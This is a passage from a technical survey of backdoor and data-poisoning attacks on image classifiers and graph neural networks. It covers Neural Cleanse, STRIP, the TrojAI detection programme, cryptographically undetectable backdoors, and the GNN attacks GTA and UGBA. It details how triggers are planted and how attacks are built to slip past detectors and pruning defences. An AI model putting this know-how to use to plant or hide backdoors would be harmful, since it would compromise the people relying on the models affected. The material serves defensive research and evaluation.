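Schwarzschild and colleagues then gave all the attacks the same task. The victim trained from scratch with augmentation, and no pixel could change by more than 8. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could poison 500 images (1%), and they averaged the results over three kinds of network. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, the attacker could poison 250 images, and they ran only 25 trials. Besides the attacks above, they tested Bullseye Polytope, which also surrounds the target, and a hidden-trigger backdoor, which makes poisoned images collide with a picture that carries the trigger.

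| Success rate, training from scratch (%) | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 1.3 | 4 |
| Zhu's attack | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 2.3 | 44 |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 2.7 | 0 |
| Gradient matching | 26.0 | 32 |

On CIFAR-10, every attack except gradient matching failed. Even without poisoning, a ResNet-18 with 95% clean accuracy would confuse a given image with a given wrong class about 0.6% of the time, so a 1% success rate is close to no effect. Gradient matching worked best when the victim used the same design as the attacker's surrogate, with a success rate of 45% on ResNet-18 compared with 8% on the older VGG11. Geiping and colleagues raised the average success rate to about 41% by using six surrogates of three designs.

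The ranking of attacks changes when the victim reuses an encoder and trains only the last layer. In that setting, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew the encoder, but in only 8.5% when the attacker did not.

The poisoning rate, the usual measure of an attacker's budget, is also unreliable. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% and varied the size of the training set. When they went from 5 poisoned images out of 500 to 500 out of 50,000, the success rate of Zhu's attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the label-consistent backdoor rose from 6% to 92%. Even 1% may be more than a real attacker can manage. When the researchers searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, no website supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, an attacker who poisoned a tenth of one class would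 poison only 0.01% of the images.

Researchers still test defences against these attacks. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning training data, uses feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching as its three examples of clean-label targeted poisoning. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Yasur, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) surveys 18 methods for image classifiers. It lists evaluation among the open challenges and proposes a standard format for reporting results so that other researchers can reproduce and compare them.

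## Finding a backdoor in an image classifier: Neural Cleanse and the TrojAI programme

A company can't determine whether its classifier has a backdoor by testing it on ordinary images. Defenders therefore look for traces of a backdoor in the training images, the finished model, or the inputs it receives once in use. Each method depends on an assumption about how backdoors behave, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to design a backdoor that violates it.

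### Searching the training data

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) start by training a network on the suspect data. For each class, they compute the features $\phi(x_i)$ of all its images, subtract the average $\mu$, and find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. Each image then gets a score:

$$s_i=\big((\phi(x_i)-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

They delete the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

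This works if the poisoned images lie far enough from the clean ones in feature space. Suppose the features of a class vary by $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the images is poisoned and centred at a distance $d$ from the clean ones. Along the line between the two centres, the variance rises to

$$\sigma^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,d^2$$

With 5% of the class poisoned and $d=10\sigma$, this is $5.75\sigma^2$, so the direction stands out. With 1% poisoned and $d=5\sigma$, it is only $1.25\sigma^2$, which is easy to miss in real data because some directions vary more than others even without poisoning. The defender also has to estimate the largest number of poisoned images the class could contain, because Tran and colleagues delete 1.5 times that number. On CIFAR-10, deleting these images made most of the backdoors they tested ineffective.

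Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed the same year, splits the images of each class into two groups according to their activations in the network's last hidden layer. In a clean class, the groups tend to be of comparable size. In a poisoned class, the smaller group may contain the poisoned images, because the network uses different features to assign them the same label. For example, it recognises a real speed limit sign by its digits but labels a poisoned stop sign "speed limit" because of its sticker. To check a suspicious group, the defender trains a new network without it and uses that network to classify the group's images. If the new network classifies them as stop signs, their "speed limit" labels were probably false.

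The method assumes that poisoned images are a minority of their class and that their labels are wrong. Correctly labelled poisoned images are harder to find, and filters of this kind did little better than guessing at detecting those made by gradient matching.

An attacker can also try to stop the poisoned images from forming a group. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2020) train a second network to distinguish poisoned features from clean ones, and train the classifier to produce features that the second network can't separate. Only someone who runs the training can do this. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that a data supplier can get a similar effect by adding images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then can't learn to rely on the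 trigger alone, and the features of the poisoned images move closer to those of clean ones.

### Neural Cleanse step by step

A customer who receives a finished model usually has no training data to search. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for a backdoor using only the model and a small set of clean images. Making a clean network classify every image as a speed limit sign requires changing a large part of each image. If the network has a backdoor for that class, changing an area the size of the trigger is enough.

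For each class $c$, the defender searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that together send all the clean images to $c$. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the original image:

$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta$$

The search minimises

$$\sum_x \ell\big(f(x'),c\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to $c$. The second is the size of the mask, the sum of its values over all pixels. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search to make the mask as small as possible while the model still assigns at least 99% of the altered images to $c$. The defender repeats the search for every class and compares the mask sizes.

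Suppose a model with ten classes gives masks of size 20, 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103 and 105. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The median size is 99.5.
2. The distances from the median are 79.5, 4.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 5.5. Their own median, the median absolute deviation, is 2.5.
3. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 3.7. For normally distributed data, this factor turns the median absolute deviation into an estimate of the standard deviation.
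4. The class with the mask of size 20 scores $79.5/3.7\approx 21$, far above the threshold of 2. The largest mask scores about 1.5, and the method would ignore a high score there anyway, since only small masks are suspicious.

An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates it. In this example the standard deviation is about 24, and the suspicious class lies only 3 standard deviations below the average.

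A threshold of 2 is not very strict for a model with many classes. If the mask sizes of a clean model followed a normal distribution, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. With ten classes, about one clean model in five would trigger a false alarm, and with 43 classes more than half would. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, however, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and the clean ones below 2.

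The search also gives the defender an approximate copy of the trigger, often smaller than the original because the network may have learned only part of it. To repair the models, Wang and colleagues added this copy to clean images, kept the correct labels, and trained each model a little further. This reduced the attack success rate to below 7% in all six models.

Neural Cleanse assumes that one small pattern makes the model classify images of every other class as the target class. The BadNets attack that made the model classify each triggered digit as the next digit up breaks this assumption, because the triggered images don't all end up in one class. A trigger that only works on stop signs also breaks it. A defender can search for a trigger for each pair of source and target classes separately, but a model with 120 classes has 14,280 such pairs.

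Other attacks do not use one fixed pattern. Nguyen and Tran (2020) train a second network that produces a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image does not work on another. In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues conclude that many classic tools for cleaning data and reconstructing triggers work against reusable patches but are less effective against triggers that vary by image and backdoors written directly into the weights.

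### Screening inputs and pruning neurons

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input as it arrives. It blends the input with many clean images, one at a time, and measures how much the model's predictions vary. If the input is clean, such as an ordinary photo of a stop sign, the predictions should vary with the image blended in. If the input carries a strong trigger, the model predicts the target class almost every time.

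STRIP measures this variation by the average entropy of the model's output probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ over the blended images:

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log_2 p_k$$

With ten classes, the entropy is 3.3 bits when the model is completely uncertain and about 0.2 bits when it assigns 98% to one class and spreads the rest evenly. The defender measures the entropy of known clean inputs, chooses a cut-off that wrongly rejects, say, 1% of them, and rejects any new input whose entropy is below it. At this setting, Gao and colleagues missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs overall.

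The method detects only triggers that survive blending and work whatever else is in the picture. A trigger that works only on stop signs may fail once another image covers the sign, and the entropy then looks normal. Abbasi and colleagues add that screening slows the system down and rejects some legitimate inputs.

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tries to remove a backdoor without first checking whether there is one. Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had worked on BadNets, where they found neurons that were active only when the sticker was present. The defender runs clean images through the model, ranks the neurons by activity, and deletes the least active ones until accuracy begins to fall. This assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on clean images.

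Liu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence. The attacker first prunes the idle neurons, trains the backdoor into those that remain, and then puts the idle ones back as decoys. The defender prunes the decoys and leaves the backdoor in place. Liu and colleagues therefore follow pruning with fine-tuning on clean data. Because the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task, fine-tuning changes the weights that the backdoor depends on. In the best case, the attack success rate fell to zero and clean accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points, but in other cases pruning and fine-tuning together only weakened the backdoor.

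### TrojAI: thousands of models to inspect

The researchers who developed these methods mostly tested them on a few models they had trained themselves. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency, set up a larger test called TrojAI, which it announced in February 2019. Work began in 2020. IARPA's *TrojAI* page describes the aim as software that can detect a trojan in a finished AI system before anyone deploys it. The main teams came from the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, together with their university partners.

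The test teams, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trained models with and without backdoors. They published some of the models for the research teams to practise on and kept the rest secret. Each research team submitted its detector as a software package, and NIST ran it on the secret models, using machines with no network connection. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, count 19,264 models over the programme, about half of them with a backdoor. The models include image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

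In the first image rounds, the models classified made-up traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and the trigger was a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background. Later triggers worked only on one class, only in one part of the sign, or only in one colour. To make sure a model learned such a condition, the test team also trained it on correctly labelled images that contained the trigger but did not meet the condition. Some models had up to four triggers. Others responded to a photo filter, such as a sepia tint over the whole image, which violates Neural Cleanse's assumption that the trigger is a small patch.

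The first practice set had 1,000 models. The test team later made these sets much smaller because a defender will rarely have hundreds of labelled examples of backdoored models.

### Scoring the detectors

A detector gave each model a probability $q$ of having a backdoor. NIST first scored these answers by cross-entropy, which is $-\ln q$ for a backdoored model and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a clean one. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.69. Confident mistakes score much worse. For example, an answer of 0.999 for a clean model scores 6.9. Reese and colleagues report that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers.

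NIST later made the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) the main measure. It is the chance that a detector gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector can do better than guessing on AUC but worse on cross-entropy. In August 2020, the Indiana University team's detector had an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than answering 0.5 every time.

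A high AUC on a test set where half the models are backdoored can also make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, it will flag 9 of those 10 and 99 clean models.

### Reconstructing triggers or reading weights

The teams relied mainly on trigger inversion and weight analysis. Trigger inversion reconstructs a trigger from the model, as Neural Cleanse does. Weight analysis computes statistics of the model's weights, without running the model, and trains a second classifier on them to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

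Weight analysis can detect a backdoor because the backdoor widens the range of images that the model must assign to the target class. Normally, a model labels an image "speed limit" only if it has features typical of speed limit signs. With a backdoor that works on every image, the model must also give that label to stop signs, warning signs and anything else that carries the trigger. A team at the University of California, San Diego found that the last layer's positive weights for the target class then grow unusually large. Adding up the weights for each class and testing for an outlier can reveal the target.

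In the first four image rounds, held in 2020 and 2021, the best trigger-inversion detectors reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93. Reese and colleagues give results for both approaches in three later rounds. The models in two of these rounds were object detectors, which find and classify several objects in one picture.

| Round | Trigger inversion, best AUC | Weight analysis, best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
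| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Weight analysis did best on the traffic signs in the August 2022 round and worst on the last object detectors, in the February 2023 round. One weight-analysis method scored 0.99 on the traffic signs and 0.52, close to chance, on the object detectors. Reese and colleagues note that the August round used only two network designs and one dataset, which favours a classifier that learns from examples, whereas the February round was more varied.

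Detection also depends on how the victim's model was trained. If an attacker fine-tunes a well-known public model, the defender can subtract the original weights and examine the difference. Models trained from scratch have no such reference, and their neurons may be in any order. On digit-recognition models trained from random weights in a separate 2022 competition, a linear classifier detected backdoors from the weights with an AUC of only 0.54. Sorting the weights by size, which removed the effect of neuron order, raised the AUC to 0.87.

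Weight analysis was harder on larger models because they have more spare capacity, so many small changes can add up to a backdoor without any of them standing out. Trigger inversion is slow. In the August 2022 round, detectors had ten minutes per model, but existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, needed about 50 hours on average. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds, partly by dropping unpromising candidates early. The final report calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew.

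### False alarms and detectors that don't transfer

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A badly trained model may confuse two classes often enough to look backdoored. Even a good model can have what Reese and colleagues call a natural trojan, a shortcut it learned from unpoisoned data. For example, if most cows in the training images stand on grass, grass alone may make the model more likely to answer "cow". An attacker can exploit such a shortcut without having interfered with the training.

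The Purdue team built a tool called Ex-Ray to separate natural triggers from planted ones. It first finds the features that distinguish two classes in clean images, such as the shape of the nose in photographs of two people. If a reconstructed trigger changes mostly the same features, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. This improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. A natural trigger can still be a security problem, so a model may be unsafe even if Ex-Ray finds no planted trigger.

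Detectors also tended to work well only on the round they were built for. When the test team ran detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds, SRI's entry for February 2021 did poorly on the two earlier rounds, despite doing well on its own. The Purdue team's entries transferred better with each round, although its first attempts in February 2021 had fitted the published models closely and done badly on the secret ones. All three rounds had the same basic task, and the teams needed considerable further work to move to a different kind of data.

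The secret models were also not designed to evade the detectors, as a determined attacker's would be. Some of the programme's researchers designed such an attack, called GRASP. Most triggers still work when slightly altered, so a gradient-based search has a broad region to find. GRASP changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, so that the search misses the trigger but the trigger still works. Reese and colleagues report that GRASP bypassed gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor easier for other defences to remove. The competition's AUCs therefore measure how well detectors find ordinary backdoors, not ones built to evade them.

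### Repairing a model

From 2022 the programme also worked on removing backdoors, since throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. NIST scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

A repair that lowers the ASR from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 95% to 90% scores $0.9\times 0.947=0.85$. If the model had no backdoor, the first factor counts as 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy the repair preserves.

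Simple weight pruning reached a fidelity of 0.52 on image classifiers. SRI trained a separate network on 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored, to correct a model's internal activations while it runs. This method reached a fidelity of 0.94 or 0.97 (the final report gives both figures) and left an attack success rate of 7%. It requires known backdoored models for the same kind of task, which few companies have.

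The best entry for repairing language models scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time after the repair. An entry under the name of NIST's own example code scored 0.45, so the best team improved on it only slightly. Clean models account for much of both scores, because an entry gets full marks for leaving a clean model unchanged. The final report lists the complete removal of backdoors as an unsolved problem and recommends that organisations combine several safeguards, including checking where data and models come from and monitoring models after deployment.

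### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors evade every detector of this kind, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In the paper, the attacker trains the model for a customer, and there are separate proofs for a customer who can only query the model and for one who can read all its weights.

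For the customer with query access, the attacker uses a digital signature scheme. A secret key produces signatures, and a public key checks them. Let $f$ be an honestly trained model. The attacker delivers

$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's choice}&\text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature}\\ f(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attacker can hide a signature in tiny changes to an image's pixels. The customer would have to forge a signature to find any input on which $\tilde f$ and $f$ differ. If secure signature schemes exist, no efficient procedure can do this with more than a negligible chance of success, even if the customer has $f$ for comparison. Seeing one activated image does not help someone activate the backdoor on another. But the signature check is part of the model, so a customer who can inspect its structure might notice it.

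The proof for a customer who sees every weight covers a narrower class of models. These compute random Fourier features, an older technique with a random first layer:

$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

The vectors $w_i$ normally come from a Gaussian distribution and stay fixed. Training adjusts only a linear classifier on top, whose answer is the sign of $\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x)$. The attacker picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $w_i$ so that it still looks Gaussian but $w_i\cdot s$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Since $\cos(2\pi(t+\tfrac12))=-\cos(2\pi t)$, adding $s$ to an input reverses every feature:

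$$\phi_i(x+s)\approx-\phi_i(x)$$

The sum changes sign, and the model gives the opposite answer. The attacker used clean data and the correct training procedure, and tampered only with the random numbers. To tell these $w_i$ from ones drawn honestly, the customer would have to solve the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one hidden ReLU layer, under a different hardness assumption.

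This also limits what any certificate of robustness can show. A model with such a backdoor can pass every efficient test that a robust model without one passes, even though the attacker can change its answer on almost any input.

The TrojAI results are consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that someone can build an undetectable backdoor. Ordinary poisoning leaves traces because nothing in the training hides them. A person who only supplies data cannot use either of the theorem's constructions, because one requires adding a signature check and the other requires choosing the model's random numbers. The proof for arbitrary classifiers also applies only to customers who query the model from outside, whereas trigger inversion uses the model's weights to compute gradients. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended undetectability to deep networks whose weights the customer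 can see, but their attacker must first pass the model through a form of cryptographic obfuscation that is far from practical at this scale.

A customer can also prevent the attack on random features without detecting anything if they choose the random numbers and can verify that the trainer used them. Reese and colleagues credit Goldwasser and co-authors with evidence that a defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it.

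## Fake accounts as triggers: backdoors in graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as the accounts and friendships of a social network or the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies graph data by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. An attacker can therefore change how the model classifies a user by linking a few fake accounts to the user, without editing the user's profile.

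### Message passing on a small social network

A GNN works in rounds, which researchers call message passing. In each round, it computes a new list of numbers for every node from the node's own list and those of its neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a common design, roughly takes an average:

$$h_v^{(k)}=\sigma\Big(W^{(k)}\,\frac{1}{|N(v)|+1}\sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

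Here $h_v^{(0)}$ holds the original features of node $v$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $W^{(k)}$ is a matrix learned during training, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. After $K$ rounds, a node can affect others up to $K$ links away.

Suppose a model with one round of averaging labels accounts "spammer" or "normal" using two features. The first, $x_1$, is −1 for behaviour typical of a spammer and 1 for normal behaviour. The second, $x_2$, is 0 for every ordinary account. The model averages each feature over an account and its friends, and labels the account "normal" if $w_1\bar x_1+w_2\bar x_2$ is above zero. A spammer with $x_1=-1$ has three friends, whose $x_1$ values are −1, −1 and 1. The attacker then links the spammer to three fake accounts, each with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$.

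| | $\bar x_1$ | $\bar x_2$ | Clean model, $w=(1,0)$ | Backdoored model, $w=(1,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer and three friends | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50, "spammer" | −0.50, "spammer" |
| With three fake accounts | −0.29 | 0.43 | −0.29, "spammer" | 0.57, "normal" |

The backdoored weights are those of the two-input model discussed earlier, and for the same reason they don't change the results for ordinary accounts. Fake accounts can sometimes fool a clean model too, in a node injection attack, which involves no poisoning. If all three fake accounts had $x_1=1$, the average would rise to 0.14 and the clean model would also output "normal".

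This example is node classification, in which the model learns from the labeled nodes of one large graph and labels the rest. In graph classification, the model gives a single label to each whole graph, such as a molecule or a map of which functions in a program call each other. Attack success rates for the two tasks are not comparable, because a trigger can take up a large part of a small graph but only a tiny part of a social network.

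### A fixed random subgraph

In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2021), Zhang, Jia and colleagues attacked graph classifiers. One of their datasets treats the detection of fake Twitter users as graph classification. Each of its 1,481 graphs contains a user, the user's followers and the accounts the user follows, and is labeled "fake" or "genuine".

Their trigger is a random pattern of links among $t$ nodes, in which each pair has an 80% chance of a link. To insert it, the attacker picks $t$ nodes of the graph at random and replaces the links among them with the pattern. The attack adds no nodes. By default, $t$ was 20% of the average graph size, which comes to 13 nodes on Twitter. Zhang and colleagues put the trigger into 5% of the training graphs, about 49 on Twitter, and changed their labels to the target class. They also measured how often graphs from other classes received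 the target label when the trigger was missing from training, from testing or from both:

| Graphs given the target label (%) | Bitcoin transactions | Twitter users | Scientific collaborations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 40 | 19 | 25 |
| Trigger in training only | 45 | 28 | 37 |
| Trigger in testing only | 51 | 24 | 52 |
| Trigger in both | 78 | 82 | 75 |

The classifiers were not very accurate even without the backdoor (71% on Twitter, compared with 69% with it), so part of each success rate is ordinary error. On the Bitcoin data, the trigger misled even a clean model half the time. The backdoor's effect is clearest on Twitter, where the trigger had little effect on a model trained on clean data.

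The exact pattern hardly mattered. When Zhang and colleagues drew a new random pattern for every graph, the ASR on Twitter was 81%. The network had apparently learned to recognise an unusually dense patch of links rather than one particular arrangement. Placement mattered more. Putting the trigger among nodes that already had many links to each other lowered the ASR on Twitter to 28%.

The researchers tested a defence in which the model classified 100 thinned-out copies of each graph and took a majority vote. On Twitter, this lowered the attack success rate by 39 percentage points and accuracy by 2. The defence had almost no effect when the trigger was 30% of the average graph size instead of 20%.

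### GTA: a new trigger for every input

A fixed trigger doesn't adapt to the graph around it, and a defender who has found it once can search for it everywhere. In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) introduced the Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA), which trains a generator to make a different trigger for each input. The attacker publishes a doctored GNN that turns graphs into lists of numbers, and the victim adds a classifier and fine-tunes the system. The attacker knows neither the classifier nor the fine-tuning method, but has a small sample (1% by default) of the data for the victim's task.

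The generator starts from a small part of the graph and computes an encoding of each node and its surroundings. It links two nodes in the trigger if their encodings are similar enough, and computes new features for each node. The trigger then replaces that part of the graph. For graph classification, the attack also searches for the part of the graph that most resembles the trigger, so that the replacement changes as little as possible.

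Xi and colleagues alternate between two training goals:

- Graphs with a trigger should get nearly the same list of numbers as real graphs of the target class. This is feature collision again, except that the attacker can now change the encoder too.
- Clean graphs should get nearly the same list as they did from the original GNN.

Neither goal mentions a final label, which is why the attacker can do without the victim's classifier.

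When the model classified whole graphs, GTA's ASR was at least 91.4%. When the model classifies nodes, the attacker replaces one part of a large graph and tries to change the predicted labels of all unlabelled nodes within $K$ links of it. GTA's ASR on this task was 89.7% on a network of Bitcoin transactions, compared with 68.6% for the best fixed trigger, and 69.1% on a network of Facebook pages, compared with 59.6%. Xi and colleagues suggest that Facebook was harder because its features are all zeros and ones, which gives the generator less to adjust.

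They also adapted Neural Cleanse to graphs. With a fixed trigger, the smallest change needed to move graphs into a class differed clearly between the target class and the other one. With GTA, which gives each input its own trigger, the smallest changes for the two classes were similar to those in a clean model.

### Homophily and the pruning defence

Both designs left a trace in the links. In most real networks, linked nodes tend to be alike: friends share interests, and papers cite papers on the same subject. This tendency is called homophily. A defender can measure the likeness of two linked nodes by the cosine similarity of their features:

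$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{x_u\cdot x_v}{\|x_u\|\,\|x_v\|}$$

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, tested two simple defences based on this. Prune deletes the 10% of links with the lowest similarity. Prune+LD ("label discarding") also discards the labels of the nodes at both ends of each deleted link, since some of those labels may be false.

They ran the test on OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers in 40 classes. To compare the two earlier attacks on this task, they used versions that differ from the originals: the attacker attaches three new nodes to each poisoned node and gives that node the target label. With 2,400 poisoned nodes, the results were:

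| | ASR, random trigger (%) | ASR, GTA (%) | Clean accuracy, GTA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.8 | 94.8 | 65.6 |
| Prune | 31.2 | 1.4 | 64.5 |
| Prune+LD | 15.3 | 0.04 | 64.1 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the ASR of the same random trigger with 2,400 poisoned nodes is 85.9%. The two figures for GTA agree.)

The more sophisticated attack, GTA, did worse. Its training goals don't require a trigger to resemble the node it joins. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (2024) explains that the generator then drifts towards odd features because a victim's model more easily learns to associate an outlier with the target class. The random trigger's features came from a bell curve fitted to real nodes, which probably helped some of its links survive.

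Both attacks also needed many poisoned nodes. With 80, the attack success rate was only 37.4% for GTA and below 0.1% for the random trigger.

### UGBA: choosing the nodes

Dai and colleagues designed UGBA (Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack) to need fewer poisoned nodes and to survive pruning. The attacker has the training graph but does not know the victim's model. They can attach new nodes and assign labels before training, and can later attach new nodes to any target.

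GTA's poisoned nodes in this comparison were a random selection, which may include many near-duplicates. UGBA tries to cover the variety of the graph instead. The attacker trains a GCN on the labelled nodes and uses it to compute a representation $h_i$ of every unlabelled node, which reflects both the node's features and its surroundings. For each class except the target class, a standard clustering method (K-means) sorts these representations into groups. The attacker takes the same number of nodes from each group, according to the score

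$$m(v_i)=\|h_i-h_c\|+\lambda\,\deg(v_i)$$

where $h_c$ is the centre of the group, $\deg(v_i)$ is the number of links the node has, and $\lambda$ sets how much the links count.

Dai and colleagues want nodes close to the centre, because a trigger that works on a typical node will probably work on similar ones. They also want nodes with few links, because a false label on a well-connected node affects many neighbours and could lower accuracy noticeably. Both criteria favour nodes with low scores, but they write in both the main text and the appendix that the attack selects the nodes with the highest scores.

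With $\lambda=0.01$, a paper at distance 0.2 from the centre of its group with 3 links scores 0.23, and a paper in the same group at distance 1.5 with 40 links scores 1.90. Choosing the highest score would therefore select the untypical, well-connected paper, the opposite of what the method is meant to select. The wording is most likely a slip, or the formula lacks a minus sign. Dai and colleagues have published their code and the lists of nodes they selected, so anyone repeating the experiment can check.

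### UGBA: making the trigger

A small neural network takes the features of the node under attack and produces the features of three new nodes and the links among them. The attacker joins this trigger to the node. During training, a penalty applies to every link in the trigger and to the link that attaches it:

$$\max\big(0,\;T-\text{sim}(j,k)\big)$$

The threshold $T$ was 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, so a link between nodes with a similarity of 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.2, and a link between nodes with a similarity of 0.85 gets no penalty.

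The trigger also has to work on a model that the attacker has never seen and that will train on the poisoned graph. UGBA handles this as a bilevel problem with a two-layer GCN as the surrogate. Let $\theta_g$ be the generator's parameters, $\theta_s$ the surrogate's, $v\oplus g_v$ a node with its trigger, and $E_v$ the links that come with the trigger. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta_g}\ \sum_v \ell\big(f_{\theta_s^*}(v\oplus g_v),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)+\beta\sum_v\sum_{(j,k)\in E_v}\max\big(0,T-\text{sim}(j,k)\big)$$

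where $\theta_s^*$ is the result of training the surrogate on the poisoned graph. The first sum runs over all nodes of the training graph, not just the poisoned ones, so that the generator also works on nodes it will meet later.

Fully training the surrogate after each change to the generator would take too long, so UGBA alternates between training the surrogate for five steps and the generator for one. On OGB-arxiv, the whole process took 42 seconds on one graphics card.

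### What UGBA achieved

In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues poisoned 160 nodes of OGB-arxiv. They averaged the results over three GNN designs, with five runs of each.

| | ASR, random trigger (%) | ASR, GTA (%) | ASR, UGBA (%) | Clean accuracy, UGBA (%) | Accuracy without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 11.3 | 75.0 | 96.6 | 64.1 | 65.5 |
| Prune | 0.01 | 0.01 | 93.1 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
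| Prune+LD | 0.02 | 0.03 | 91.0 | 63.2 | 62.2 |

Two new nodes per trigger worked about as well as three, but with only one, the attack success rate under Prune+LD fell to 65.2%. Dai and colleagues compared UGBA with two node injection attacks. Against a pruned GCN on OGB-arxiv, those attacks succeeded about 66% of the time, while UGBA succeeded 94% of the time.

The paper stresses how small the attack is, with 160 poisoned nodes out of 169,000, or 0.09%. But most nodes had no label and contributed nothing to the training loss. Only about 10% had labels for training, so the poisoned nodes were about 1% of the labelled ones, a fairer figure to compare with the poisoning rates of image attacks. Their share of the target class was larger still. If all 40 classes were the same size, each would have about 420 labelled nodes, and 160 poisoned ones would make up more than a quarter of the target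 class. The attack also added 480 trigger nodes to the training graph.

The pruning test was narrow. On OGB-arxiv, deleting the lowest 10% of links removes those with a similarity below about 0.8, and UGBA's $T$ was also 0.8, so the generator learned to keep similarity just above the defender's cut-off. A defender who pruned more links would lose more genuine ones but might catch the trigger. Dai and colleagues do not report such a test.

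UGBA also works best with a single target class. In *Attack by Yourself* (2024), UGBA's ASR on Flickr, a network of images with seven classes, fell from 99.7% with one target class to 65.5% with three and 24.7% with all seven.

### Graph triggers with correct labels

UGBA depends on false labels. In 2023, Dai and colleagues considered these easy to plant, since social networks collect many labels from user reports. Enyan Dai, the first author, later co-wrote *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026), which instead calls changing the labels impractical in many applications, because experts assign them and companies such as Twitter store them in well-protected systems.

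A clean-label attacker can attach triggers only to nodes that really belong to the target class. When Zhang, Ma and Dai restricted the older attacks in this way, UGBA had an ASR of 69.7% and GTA 37.2% against a GCN on OGB-arxiv. On Pubmed, another citation network, increasing the number of poisoned nodes from 100 to 300 raised UGBA's ASR only from 71.1% to 71.5%.

Turner and colleagues found the same cause with images. A node's genuine neighbours are already enough to predict its label, so the model can fit the example without using the trigger. Zhang, Ma and Dai checked this by listing the three nodes that most influenced the model's answer on each poisoned node. On Cora, a small citation network, UGBA's trigger nodes made up 42% of the nodes listed, compared with 12% for random triggers.

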